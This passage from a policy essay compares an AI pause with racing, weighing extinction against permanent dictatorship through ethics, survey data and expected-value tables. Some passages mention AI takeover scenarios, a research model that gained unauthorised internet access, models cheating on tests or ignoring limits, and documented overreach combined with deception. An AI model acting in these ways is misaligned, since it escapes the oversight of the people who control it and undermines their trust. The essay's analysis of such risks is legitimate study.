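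But nuclear inspectors have an easier job. The computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability falls threefold each year as researchers publish better methods, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not fall like this. Few people have any use for enriched uranium, while companies everywhere use AI chips. Nuclear inspection can also fail sometimes without ending civilisation. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and did the same. Scher and colleagues think a single failure with superintelligence could be as bad as a large nuclear war. A government could therefore justify more surveillance to enforce an AI pause than to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

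Nuclear policy has restricted people as well as materials. America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. After the Cold War, an international centre gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. America remained a democracy despite its secrecy law, so restrictions on one field of research need not lead to dictatorship. AI research would be harder to restrict because it is far more valuable commercially and overlaps with much of ordinary computing.

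### An AI executive or a head of state

Readers of a post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued over whether a pause would make a world dictator more or less likely. A supporter of pausing said a race might produce superintelligence before governments understood what was happening, and leave OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as permanent world dictator. A critic answered that MIRI's plan would give somebody "draconian control" over the world's computing power. The critic thought this would very likely increase the risk of a permanent dictator, who would more probably be a head of state than the head of a company.

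The supporter replied that each country would enforce the treaty within its own borders, so a leader who tried to build dangerous AI would risk war, as with nuclear weapons. The critic thought this comparison failed because uranium is only one input to electricity, so governments can control uranium without controlling how everyone uses electricity. AI chips, however, are themselves a general-purpose technology. The critic also doubted that America or China would risk war unless they thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Meanwhile, every country in the treaty would have the tools of authoritarian control.

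The critic is right that a treaty could make domestic repression easier even if it prevented world conquest. A dictator could use chip registers and interviews with researchers against opponents without breaking any international rule. But the critic overstates the treaty's reach in claiming that it would severely limit every person and industry, because the draft doesn't restrict small computers and allows existing AI. That claim would become more accurate if the research ban failed.

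The supporter is right that controlling chips is not the same as having a superintelligence. A president who controlled every American data centre could cut off his opponents' computing power, but he could not use that control to conquer China. To build a much stronger AI, he would have to get past Chinese inspectors and spies. An executive who already had a superintelligence might face no comparable obstacle. The treaty therefore seems better than an uncontrolled race at preventing a sudden world dictatorship, but worse at preventing state power from growing gradually in each country.

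### When a pause has no end date

That gradual growth matters more the longer a pause lasts. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. He noted that some moratoriums end quickly, as the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research did, while others become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany's planned three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a complete phase-out. An AI pause might also become permanent because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe.

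Barnett argued that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. Governments have never eliminated tax havens, and a country could gain far more by breaking an AI pause than by being a tax haven. The price of computing has also halved every two to three years, so even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, a decade of progress could bring the price back down. Barnett cited an estimate of the brain's computing power which implies that 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. That ceiling would therefore be safe only while algorithms remained much less efficient than the brain.

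The comparison with tax havens is weak, because countries don't use military force against other countries for having low taxes. Barnett's argument about prices assumes that hardware keeps improving. MIRI's treaty would try to prevent that, but doing so would require the controls on research that worried him. He is probably right that a pause needs increasing control over people as the decades pass, though he admitted that his conclusion about a police state was uncertain. He would have accepted even a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence in 2023 was strong enough.

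An expiry date would help, as it would with a national regulator's powers. MIRI's draft has regular reviews but no such date, because Scher and colleagues do not know how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Bostrom warns that an international body with broad discretion over timing might postpone the launch forever. But with a fixed date, each country might spend the final year preparing to race.

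### OpenAI's pauses and the Sanders bill

Two pauses at OpenAI in 2026 offer small tests of these ideas. In August, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

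So a company can pause expensive work at short notice without government monitoring. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume, and a pause of less than two weeks is a weak test of whether it would give up a lead. The halt system could help prevent an AI from escaping control, but it offers no protection against a chief executive who wants to misuse an obedient AI.

The other test is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets safety rules. Sanders and Casar summarise the penalties in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress,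 as Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The bill is evidence that elected politicians can propose a pause through ordinary legislation aimed mainly at the people and companies developing AI. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems capable of overthrowing the American government. Because the bill has not passed, we can't learn from it how such an agency would use its powers or whether other countries would follow.

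Its design also has a weakness that matters for the risk of permanent dictatorship. The definition of banned AI includes any AI that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so officials would have a lot of room to decide which systems to ban. They would work in a cabinet-level department, whose head the President could normally dismiss, rather than in an independent regulator. Outside experts would advise the department but could not overrule it.

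## Whether permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction

People weighing the risk of human extinction against the risk of permanent dictatorship need some idea of which outcome is worse. Bryan Caplan wrote in his chapter on totalitarianism that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". 80,000 Hours describes being stuck under a stable totalitarian regime as being as bad as extinction, or worse.

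Toby Ord counts both permanent dictatorship and extinction as existential catastrophes. In passages that 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* quotes, he explains that a regime doesn't have to last forever to qualify, as long as humanity would be much more likely to collapse or die out after it ended than to go on to a good future. If all our chances were still open when it ended, Ord would call it a dark age. But putting two outcomes in the same category doesn't rank them. Someone who loses 95% of his savings is ruined, but he is still better off than if he had lost everything.

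Other people think almost any future with people in it is better than extinction, and some are even more hopeful. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the "Better Futures" series, that a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected even a global dictator to have a good chance of creating a mostly great future.

Part of this disagreement comes from imagining different rulers.

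### Four futures under one ruler

Suppose we score each year of a person's life from −10 to 10, where 0 means the year is no better or worse for them than not being alive. Extinction scores 0 because nobody would be alive. The numbers below are rough guesses.

| Future | What life is like | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sadistic | The ruler hurts people for pleasure or revenge | −8 |
| Harsh but indifferent | Most people are poor and afraid, and anyone who gets in the way goes to a camp | 1 |
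| Comfortable but unfree | People are healthy and well off but have no say in how they are governed | 5 |
| Shared power | The ruler gradually gives up power and people come to govern themselves | 7 |

The last of these eventually stops being a dictatorship, but it belongs in the comparison because nobody can know in advance which kind of ruler they will get.

If the four futures had chances of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, and equal populations, the average score would be 2.3, which is better than extinction. The chance of the sadistic future would have to rise to about 30% to bring the average down to zero. But the populations might be very unequal, because a sadist with advanced computers could create digital minds in order to hurt them. If his future contained more than about four times as many people as each of the others, the expected total would be negative even at a 10% chance. 80,000 Hours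 points out that simulated people might also be easier to oppress, because a regime that was losing control could reset the simulation to an earlier point.

### What people said about life under past tyrannies

The score for the harsh regime matters most, because small changes could push it below zero. Many people have lived under tyranny, and some of them wrote about whether they still wanted to live. Their accounts are relevant because people who prefer extinction to tyranny sometimes say that their opponents have never lived under it.

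Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz, wrote in *Man's Search for Meaning* that nearly every prisoner thought of suicide, if only briefly. Primo Levi, another survivor, recalled in *The Drowned and the Saved* that few prisoners killed themselves. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who spent eight years in Soviet prisons and camps, blessed prison for what it had taught him, but imagined the dead replying that this was easy for him to say because he had come out alive.

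The main problem with this evidence is that nearly all of it comes from survivors. They could also hope that the regime would fall or that their sentence would end. Frankl thought this hope kept people alive. He reported that deaths in his camp rose sharply between Christmas 1944 and New Year, and that the camp's chief doctor blamed the disappointment of prisoners who had expected to be home by Christmas. This is only one doctor's impression, but it suggests that the same conditions would be harder to bear under a regime everyone knew was permanent.

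Life outside the camps was much better. In 1990, a year after the army killed protesters in Beijing, people in China rated their satisfaction with life at about 7.3 out of 10 on average in the World Values Survey. Some may have been afraid to complain to a stranger, and China was no longer totalitarian by then. Still, it would be strange to conclude that most of them would have been better off dead.

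It therefore seems reasonable to give ordinary subjects of a harsh regime a low positive score and its prisoners a very negative one. If 5% of the population were in camps at −9 and everyone else scored 1.5, the average would be about 1. None of this helps much with the sadistic future, because prisoners in the past could die, and a sadist with advanced medicine might prevent that.

### What sort of person would rule

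Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic dictators were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They note that such people often rise to power, and they fear that with transformative AI one of them could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

We have no personality test for Stalin, and inferring a dictator's character from his crimes, then explaining the crimes by his character, is a little circular. But there is a separate reason to expect bad rulers. Tom Davidson, like MacAskill, suspects that the people who seize power are worse than average, as he writes in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the people who get a chance at absolute power are sadists, and that a sadist is twenty times as likely as anyone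 else to take it. About 17% of the resulting rulers would then be sadists.

Davidson also sees reason for hope, because many cruel people are cruel to get something, and a ruler with total security and unlimited wealth would have little left to get. Caplan's history is evidence against this. According to *The totalitarian threat*, the governments of countries such as Russia, Germany and China killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but only a small fraction of their brutality was needed to stay in power. Its main purpose was to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants, so Stalin and Mao would probably have remained brutal even if they had been safe.

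A ruler with AI workers would have less use for willing human servants, so he might lose interest in remaking people to serve him. But an ideologue who thought human nature was corrupt might still want to remake people, and no amount of wealth would satisfy him while they stayed as they were.

The ruler would most likely be a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies or an elected leader who joins forces with an AI company. In estimates by nonplus, these are the two most likely routes, and there is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. These figures are largely gut estimates. An elected leader has at least faced years of public scrutiny, though voters have chosen cruel people before. An autocrat who rose through a ruling party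 has had to please colleagues who may have admired ruthlessness.

Most rulers of either kind would probably be indifferent to their subjects or want them to be content. A sadistic ruler is less likely, but not unlikely enough to ignore.

### Could one person's values lead to a great future?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be.

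Forethought raises several objections to the hope that superintelligent advisers would help a dictator work out what is good and that he would then want to bring it about. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and a dictator could do the same with AI. Even if his advisers found the right answer, he might not care. He might also struggle to understand it, as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would struggle to understand online privacy. And if there are no objective moral truths, two people could both reflect carefully and still want very different things.

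Wealth might make the ruler more generous. A second palace is worth less to him than the first, so if he owned whole galaxies, he might run out of selfish uses for them and spend the rest on other people. But some of his selfish desires might grow with his wealth, such as wanting a shrine to himself in every galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the roughly $800 billion that their wealth of about $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return.

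Another advantage of sharing power among many people is that those with different values can trade. If most people care only about the Milky Way, they could keep it and let a minority with better ideas use the other galaxies. Suppose one person in a thousand has the right values. Millions of people sharing power would almost certainly include some who do, but a single ruler would have only a one in a thousand chance of having them.

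But bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture animals unless he gives her what she wants. Forethought warns that if people carried out enough such threats, the future could be worse than extinction. A lone world ruler would have no rival powerful enough to threaten him, so in this respect a single dictator might be safer than many people sharing power. Several dictators who had divided the world between them would have the drawbacks of both arrangements, because few values would be represented and there would be many opportunities for threats.

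None of this shows that a future under a dictator would be better than extinction. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says the series left out futures worse than extinction to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures very unlikely.

The estimates help explain why Ord groups the two catastrophes together. If a free future would achieve 10% of what is possible and a dictatorship 1%, we would lose ten percentage points through extinction and nine through dictatorship, which is almost as much. Under a sadistic regime at −50%, we would lose sixty points, which is why the worst rulers affect the comparison so much.

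### Verdicts from four ethical views

A total utilitarian judges a future by adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. On this view, a future is better than extinction if the total is above zero, however unfree its people are, so only the sadistic regime in the table is worse than extinction. The view also implies that a billion years of comfortable servitude is better than a thousand years of freedom followed by extinction. Many people will find that hard to accept, which is a reason to doubt that total welfare is all that matters.

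Some philosophers care only about people who already exist. They think nobody is worse off for never being born, so extinction is bad because it kills the people alive now. Someone with forty years left, who would otherwise score 5 in each, loses 200 points by dying and 160 by living those years under the harsh regime at a score of 1. On this view, extinction is worse than every future in the table except the sadistic one.

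On this view, it hardly matters whether the dictatorship is permanent, since the suffering of people born later doesn't count. That is very implausible if the dictator is a sadist. Many of the view's defenders therefore add that it is bad to create a miserable life, though not good to create a happy one. With this addition, a long dictatorship can easily be worse than extinction, but so can a long free future, because every society has some miserable people.

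People who give priority to preventing suffering have a similar difficulty. How they rank a regime depends on how heavily they weigh suffering against happiness. The harsh regime, with 5% of its people in camps, is worse than extinction if suffering counts more than about three times as much as happiness. A comfortable regime that kept 1% of its people in prison at −5 would be worse than extinction only if suffering counted about a hundred times as much. Someone who gives absolute priority to preventing suffering has to prefer a painless extinction to all four futures. Most people with such views still oppose causing extinction, partly because nearly everyone else wants to live.

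The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to the comfortable dictatorship on grounds of freedom, not welfare. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel and the slave would have no recourse. A dictator's subjects are in the same position, even if he never harms them and has brought them up to love him. Sharing power would end the domination only if he could not take the power back.

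This explains what is wrong with a comfortable dictatorship, but it doesn't show that the people living under it would be better off dead. Pettit treats freedom from domination as a good that people enjoy, and extinction would leave nobody to enjoy it. Ranking the comfortable dictatorship below extinction requires the further claim that an unfree life is not worth living. Some people believe this about their own lives and have died for it, but deciding it for eight billion others, most of whom would probably choose to live, is much harder to justify.

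### Experiments on how people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people which difference was greater, between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

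The first step kills four times as many people as the second, but only the second removes humanity's future. So a person who thinks the second step is worse finds extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues randomly gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions of the question, then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows what share of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

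| Version | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a very long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The differences from the basic question were statistically significant in both countries, except for the American result for sterility, which could have been chance. Most people seem to focus on the immediate deaths unless something directs their attention to the future. By contrast, among people who had made reducing existential risk their top cause, 86% of the 28 who answered the basic question and gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

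The rise between the last two rows is the most useful result for the comparison with dictatorship. Both versions mention the long-term future, but only one says it will be wonderful, so people evidently care how good the future is as well as whether there is one. In an earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, people who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse.

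None of the versions mentioned a dictatorship. If expecting a utopia makes extinction seem worse, expecting endless tyranny should make it seem less bad, but nobody knows by how much, or whether most people would come to prefer extinction. Researchers could easily find out by replacing the utopian text with a description of each of the four futures.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys, two in America and one in China, each with 143 to 251 people. Between 66% and 70% said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest said it would be good. The reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who died. A permanent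 dictatorship could also destroy much of humanity's progress and betray future generations, so people who give those reasons might judge it nearly as harshly.

*Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (Myers, Preston and Sanborn, 2025) compares suffering and death more directly. In three studies with 472 people in total, participants thought torturing an animal was worse than killing it. For human victims the gap shrank or reversed, and in the first study participants judged killing to be worse. This fits the idea that people especially value human survival. But participants were judging how wrong it is to torture someone, not whether a lifetime of torture is worse for the victim than death.

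### The chance of recovery

People who rank extinction as worse often say that survivors can recover. A permanent dictatorship rules out recovery by definition, but nobody living under one could be certain that it was permanent, whereas extinction certainly is. The AI-based methods of lock-in that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes might have a flaw, or the ruler might change their mind. 80,000 Hours expects that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would eventually end.

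How much the chance of recovery is worth depends on how bad life is under the regime. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it, and the regime either falls early and gives way to a free society with a score of 7, or lasts the whole time. If the regime's subjects score above zero, survival is better than extinction even without a chance of recovery. If they average −1, survival is the better bet only if the regime has more than about a 13% chance of falling early. For the sadistic regime at −8, the threshold is 53%.

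Those figures assume that people will be free once a regime falls. Ord's definition is a reminder that they may not be, because a regime could leave a population too damaged or too small to rebuild. If the sadistic regime had a 50% chance of falling early, and humanity then had a 50% chance of recovering instead of dying out, the expected score would be about −2.3.

A slim chance of escape is a good reason to prefer survival to extinction under a regime that makes life slightly worse than not existing, but not under a sadist. If he stays in power, the suffering lasts as long as the hoped-for freedom would have.

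### Everyone alive would die

Extinction would also kill about eight billion people, nearly all of whom want to live. The scores already include this loss if we count only the welfare these people would have had under the dictator. But most people think killing is a serious wrong in itself, whatever life the victim would have had.

Suppose each killing is as bad as taking away forty years of life at a score of 5, or 200 points. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as 1.6 trillion points of suffering. A dictatorship with eight billion subjects would cause that much in 25 years if their average score were −8, or in 200 years if it were −1. So the deaths weigh very heavily against extinction if the dictatorship lasts for a generation or two, but they can't settle the question if it lasts for a million years and its subjects' lives are worse than nothing.

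The comparison also depends on how humanity ends. In the sterility version of the experiment, people can no longer have children, so humanity could go extinct without anyone being killed. A dictatorship might kill many people. 80,000 Hours estimates that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century killed about as many people as both world wars combined, and none of those regimes ruled the whole world.

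### If AI outlives humanity

The future after human extinction has zero value only if it contains nothing that matters. In an AI race, the most likely cause of extinction is a misaligned AI, which would still exist afterwards and might fill the galaxy with minds it created.

Davidson leans towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than a takeover by a person. Developers train AI to be kind and honest and can watch it closely, while evolution often favoured selfishness in people. An AI is also less likely to be sadistic or vengeful. He admits that a takeover would be a sign that training had failed, and that systems trained mainly on automated tasks might care about little besides efficiency and could use the future for something almost worthless from a human point of view. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter replied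 that several people had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

An AI takeover need not cause extinction, which weakens the comparison. An AI that took power but kept people alive might well have decent values. One that killed everybody would have shown that it doesn't care much about people, so there is less reason to expect it to create a good future without them. It might create nothing of value, in which case valuing extinction at zero is about right. But it might also create vast numbers of minds to work for it without caring whether they suffered, and the result could be as bad as the harsh regime or worse.

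## Whether racing or pausing is the safer choice

The belief that permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction is a reason to race only if racing makes dictatorship less likely than pausing would. Whether it does depends on how the dictator comes to power.

| Route | Who takes power | What could stop them | What racing does | What pausing does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authoritarian regime entrenches itself at home | The ruling party or its leader | Soldiers, officials and heirs who stop cooperating | Does little to prevent it and may hasten it | Keeps the regime dependent on people for longer |
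| An authoritarian regime conquers the world | The regime's leader | Rivals with nuclear weapons or comparable AI | Makes it less likely if democracies stay ahead | Prevents it if every country pauses, but makes it more likely if only democracies do |
| A small group stages a coup | A company executive, general or head of state | Soldiers, auditors and rival AI projects | Encourages haste, secrecy and merged projects | Denies the plotters stronger AI, unless a secret project carries on |
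| An elected leader escapes the checks on power | A president or prime minister, probably with an AI company's help | Courts, legislators, voters and officials who refuse | Provides an emergency that seems to justify special powers | Gives institutions time to adapt, but may give the leader new powers of enforcement |
| A democratic coalition wins, then becomes a tyranny | Whoever controls the winner's AI | Limits that already work before the victory | Brings the victory closer | Postpones it |
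| The enforcers of a pause abuse their powers | A national leader, or two governments acting together | Vetoes, expiry dates and the need for human staff | Avoids it | Creates the danger |

Racing clearly reduces the danger of conquest by an authoritarian regime, and it avoids giving anyone the job of policing a pause, but it makes most other routes to permanent dictatorship more likely. In nonplus's estimates, the two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies and an elected leader teaming up with an AI company. Racing makes the first less likely but the second more likely, so it could easily lead to a dictatorship even if it stops an autocracy from winning.

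How much a pause helps depends on what rulers can do with existing AI. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, describes how AI could help autocrats who can't trust their subordinates, either by monitoring them more closely or by replacing them. A pause would barely affect monitoring, because software that notices a change in a local official's spending needs nothing like superintelligence. A pause would do more to prevent autocrats from replacing subordinates, but only if it started early enough and covered more than superintelligence.

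A pause would also do less to prevent the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because companies could keep replacing people with existing models for years.

Measures against one danger can make another worse. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes a choice between control and distribution in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Restricting the strongest AI to a few trusted users helps keep it away from terrorists, but it also gives those users more power over everyone else. Barak would keep restrictions narrow and aim them at specific, measurable risks. This is good advice for dangers that grow gradually, such as cyberattacks, but less helpful for a coup or an AI takeover, which might show no measurable signs until it was too late.

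Cotra sees the same problem with relying on rival companies to check one another, because a close race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe. Cotra is interested in two rules that might help. Companies would have to offer for sale any model they used internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would check that they complied.

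Both rules could apply with or without a pause, although the first could also give foreign enemies a dangerous model.

### Three estimates of the risk

Few people have put a number on the chance of permanent dictatorship. The three best-known estimates range from below 1% to about 23%, but they measure different things:

| Estimate | Figure | Outcome | Period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan (2008) | 5% | A totalitarian world government that lasts at least a thousand years | It emerges within the next thousand years | None |
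| 80,000 Hours | Below 1% | Stable totalitarianism | Roughly the next century | None |
| nonplus (November 2026) | About 23% | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | No separate deadline | Superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend |

Bryan Caplan called his 5% an unconditional probability, meaning that it reflected everything he knew at the time. His chapter also put the probability at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it fell to one. Nearly all of his worry was therefore about world government. He was writing long before today's AI, and he added on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

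80,000 Hours multiplies the chances that AI or another technology makes permanent rule possible, that somebody attempts it, and that the attempt succeeds. It gives the last step a 5% chance if the first two have happened. The total is below 1% only if the chances of the first two steps multiply to less than 20%. If each were 40%, the total would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.8%. A reader who was certain of the first two steps would get 5%.

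The 5% is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so it isn't a reason not to resist. Althaus, who co-wrote the paper on malevolent rulers, read the article as giving about a 1 in 30,000 chance that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely. He thought it considerably more likely that such a regime would control a significant part of humanity's future. He may have seen different numbers from the current ones, because 80,000 Hours has revised the article in response to feedback.

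Most of nonplus's 23% estimate involves a head of government. Company leaders acting alone account for 8 percentage points, which leaves roughly 15 for all the other routes. The ranges around these figures are wide, and even the simple model behind some of them relies on gut estimates.

The estimates cover different outcomes, so they don't show that nonplus thinks the danger is more than 23 times as great as 80,000 Hours does. A council of twenty mild rulers would count only towards nonplus's 23%, while a totalitarian party run by thousands of officials could count only towards the other two figures.

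The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. If the first has an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance given the first, the 23% shrinks to about 9%, plus whatever risk remains if either condition fails. Caplan's 5% covers ten centuries. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% per century, which is no higher than 80,000 Hours' figure.

I put the most weight on nonplus's ranking of the routes and very little on the exact percentages. None of the three estimates covers how much racing or pausing would change the risk, which anyone choosing between the two needs to know.

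### An example with invented numbers

An example can at least show which numbers matter. Score a good future as 1, extinction as 0 and a permanent dictatorship as *v*. If *v* is negative, dictatorship is worse than extinction, perhaps because the ruler is a sadist. All the probabilities below are invented:

| | Good future | Extinction | Dictatorship | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.80 + 0.10*v* |
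| Pausing | 82% | 3% | 15% | 0.82 + 0.15*v* |

Racing has a higher expected value only if 0.80 + 0.10*v* is greater than 0.82 + 0.15*v*, which means *v* must be below −0.4. If *v* is −0.2, dictatorship is worse than extinction, but pausing is still better because it cuts the risk of extinction by more than it raises the risk of dictatorship.

There is a quick way to find the break-even point for other numbers. Each percentage point of extinction that becomes a good future gains 1, and each point of good future that becomes a dictatorship loses 1 − *v*. If pausing removes *e* points of extinction risk and adds *d* points of dictatorship risk, it is better as long as *e* is greater than *d*(1 − *v*). Racing is therefore better only if *v* is below 1 − *e*/*d*:

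| Extinction risk that pausing removes | Dictatorship risk that pausing adds | Racing is better only if *v* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 1 point | −6 |
| 7 points | 5 points | −0.4 |
| 7 points | 7 points | 0 |
| 7 points | 10 points | 0.3 |

In the last row, racing can be the better choice even if dictatorship is somewhat less bad than extinction. A pause that greatly increased the risk of dictatorship would be a bad choice for almost everyone.

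The four futures under one ruler had an average score of 2.3, compared with 7 for a free society, so *v* would be about 0.33. It would fall to −0.4 only if the chance of a sadistic ruler rose from 10% to about 55%.

But the answer changes if a sadist could do far more harm than a free society could do good. Suppose a free society achieves 10% of what is possible, an ordinary dictatorship achieves 1%, and a sadistic one achieves −50%. Then *v* is 0.1 for the ordinary dictatorship and −5 for the sadistic one, and a 10% chance that the dictator is a sadist brings the average to about −0.4. People who fear a sadist with vast resources therefore have the best case for racing, but only if racing makes dictatorship less likely.

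Now suppose that it does the opposite:

| | Good future | Extinction | Dictatorship | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 75% | 10% | 15% | 0.75 + 0.15*v* |
| Pausing | 87% | 3% | 10% | 0.87 + 0.10*v* |

Racing would now be better only if *v* were above 2.4, which would make a permanent dictatorship more than twice as good as a good future. Pausing is better for every sensible value of *v*, and its advantage over racing grows as dictatorship gets worse.

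### Not knowing which choice makes dictatorship likelier

Many people will be unsure which of these two tables is closer to the truth. If they give each a 50% chance, the risk of dictatorship averages 12.5% whether we race or pause. Pausing still cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 3%, so it is the better choice no matter how bad dictatorship would be.

To prefer racing, someone has to be fairly confident that pausing is the choice that makes dictatorship more likely. The confidence needed depends on *v*:

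| Value of *v* | Confidence needed to prefer racing |
|---|---|
| −0.4 | 100% |
| −1 | 85% |
| −5 | 62% |

These figures depend on the invented seven-point gap in extinction risk, and a smaller gap would make racing easier to justify. One reason to expect a smaller gap is Barak's argument that current models usually fail in ways related to their task, such as cheating on a test or ignoring a sensible limit. If models aren't pursuing hidden goals, they won't conspire, so developers can use one to monitor another. Barak recognises that more capable models could still scheme, and METR's catalogue of incidents that combined overreach with deception is a further reason not to rely too heavily on the argument.

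Someone who thinks racing and pausing are equally likely to cause extinction would only need to compare the risk of dictatorship and the wait for AI's benefits under each.

### What happens when the pause ends

The 3% and 15% in the first example have to include everything that happens after the pause. A pause ends when governments decide AI is safe enough, when the agreement collapses, or when somebody cheats. Developers then start building again, and the world faces many of the same dangers.

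Suppose instead that the 3% risk of extinction and the 15% risk of dictatorship cover only the pause itself, leaving an 82% chance of getting through it without either. If building AI afterwards carries a 5% risk of each, half the original risks of racing, the total risk of extinction is 3% + (0.82 × 5%), or about 7%, and the total risk of dictatorship is about 19%. Racing is then better unless *v* is above 0.68, so most people's values would now favour racing instead of pausing.

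A safer pause would reverse the answer again:

| Risks during the pause (extinction, dictatorship) | Risks afterwards | Total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, 15% | 5%, 5% | 7%, 19% | Racing, unless *v* is above 0.68 |
| 1%, 3% | 5%, 5% | 6%, 8% | Pausing |
| 1%, 3% | 10%, 10% | 11%, 13% | Racing |

The second and third rows differ only in whether people use the pause well. Using it to develop safeguards can reduce both risks, while doing nothing leaves the old dangers in place and adds those of the pause itself.

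Later risks count against racing too, because a winner with a decent government might still become a dictatorship decades later. If each good future after a race had a 5% chance of ending this way, racing's risk of dictatorship would rise from 10% to 14%.

People who want a pause also have to ask whether AI companies would accept one. Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors. rahulxyz (2026) replied in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that nobody should take such statements seriously, because company leaders had signed a public warning about extinction in 2023 and had since done "approximately zero things resembling" what Amodei now proposed.

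That was slightly unfair given OpenAI's pause in August, and Anthropic has since delayed training its next system. But these are delays of weeks or months, and rahulxyz is right that companies have kept releasing stronger models while calling for restraint. A pause long enough to matter would probably have to be compulsory.

### Which pauses look safer than racing

An agreement between America and China to pause for ten or fifteen years would probably be safer than a race, if inspectors could check military projects as well as companies. It would lower the risk of losing control of AI, and the powers needed to enforce it would be much less dangerous than an unrivalled superintelligence. It would also keep rulers in both countries dependent on people, as long as it limited the use of existing AI to automate armies and police forces.

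A pause lasting several decades is harder to defend than a shorter one, because enforcing it would take more and more surveillance. That surveillance would increase the risk of dictatorship, which could eventually outweigh the reduction in extinction risk from a longer pause, but nobody knows when.

The case for a long pause by America alone is weaker still, since such a pause might give China's government the lead. A pause short enough to keep America's lead is more reasonable, but it is mostly a way of racing more carefully.

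Barak wants America and its allies to keep their edge over China mainly by building more of their own computing and energy capacity. They could do this during a negotiated pause, because a country can build power stations without training stronger models. Chinese leaders might see the new capacity as preparation for breaking the agreement, so inspectors would have to be able to check what the data centres were being used for.

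### Maximin gives no answer

Whether racing or pausing is safer depends on probabilities that nobody can establish. One response is to ignore them and use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Some people use this kind of reasoning to argue for racing because they think permanent dictatorship is the worst outcome, while others use it to argue for pausing because they think extinction is worse.

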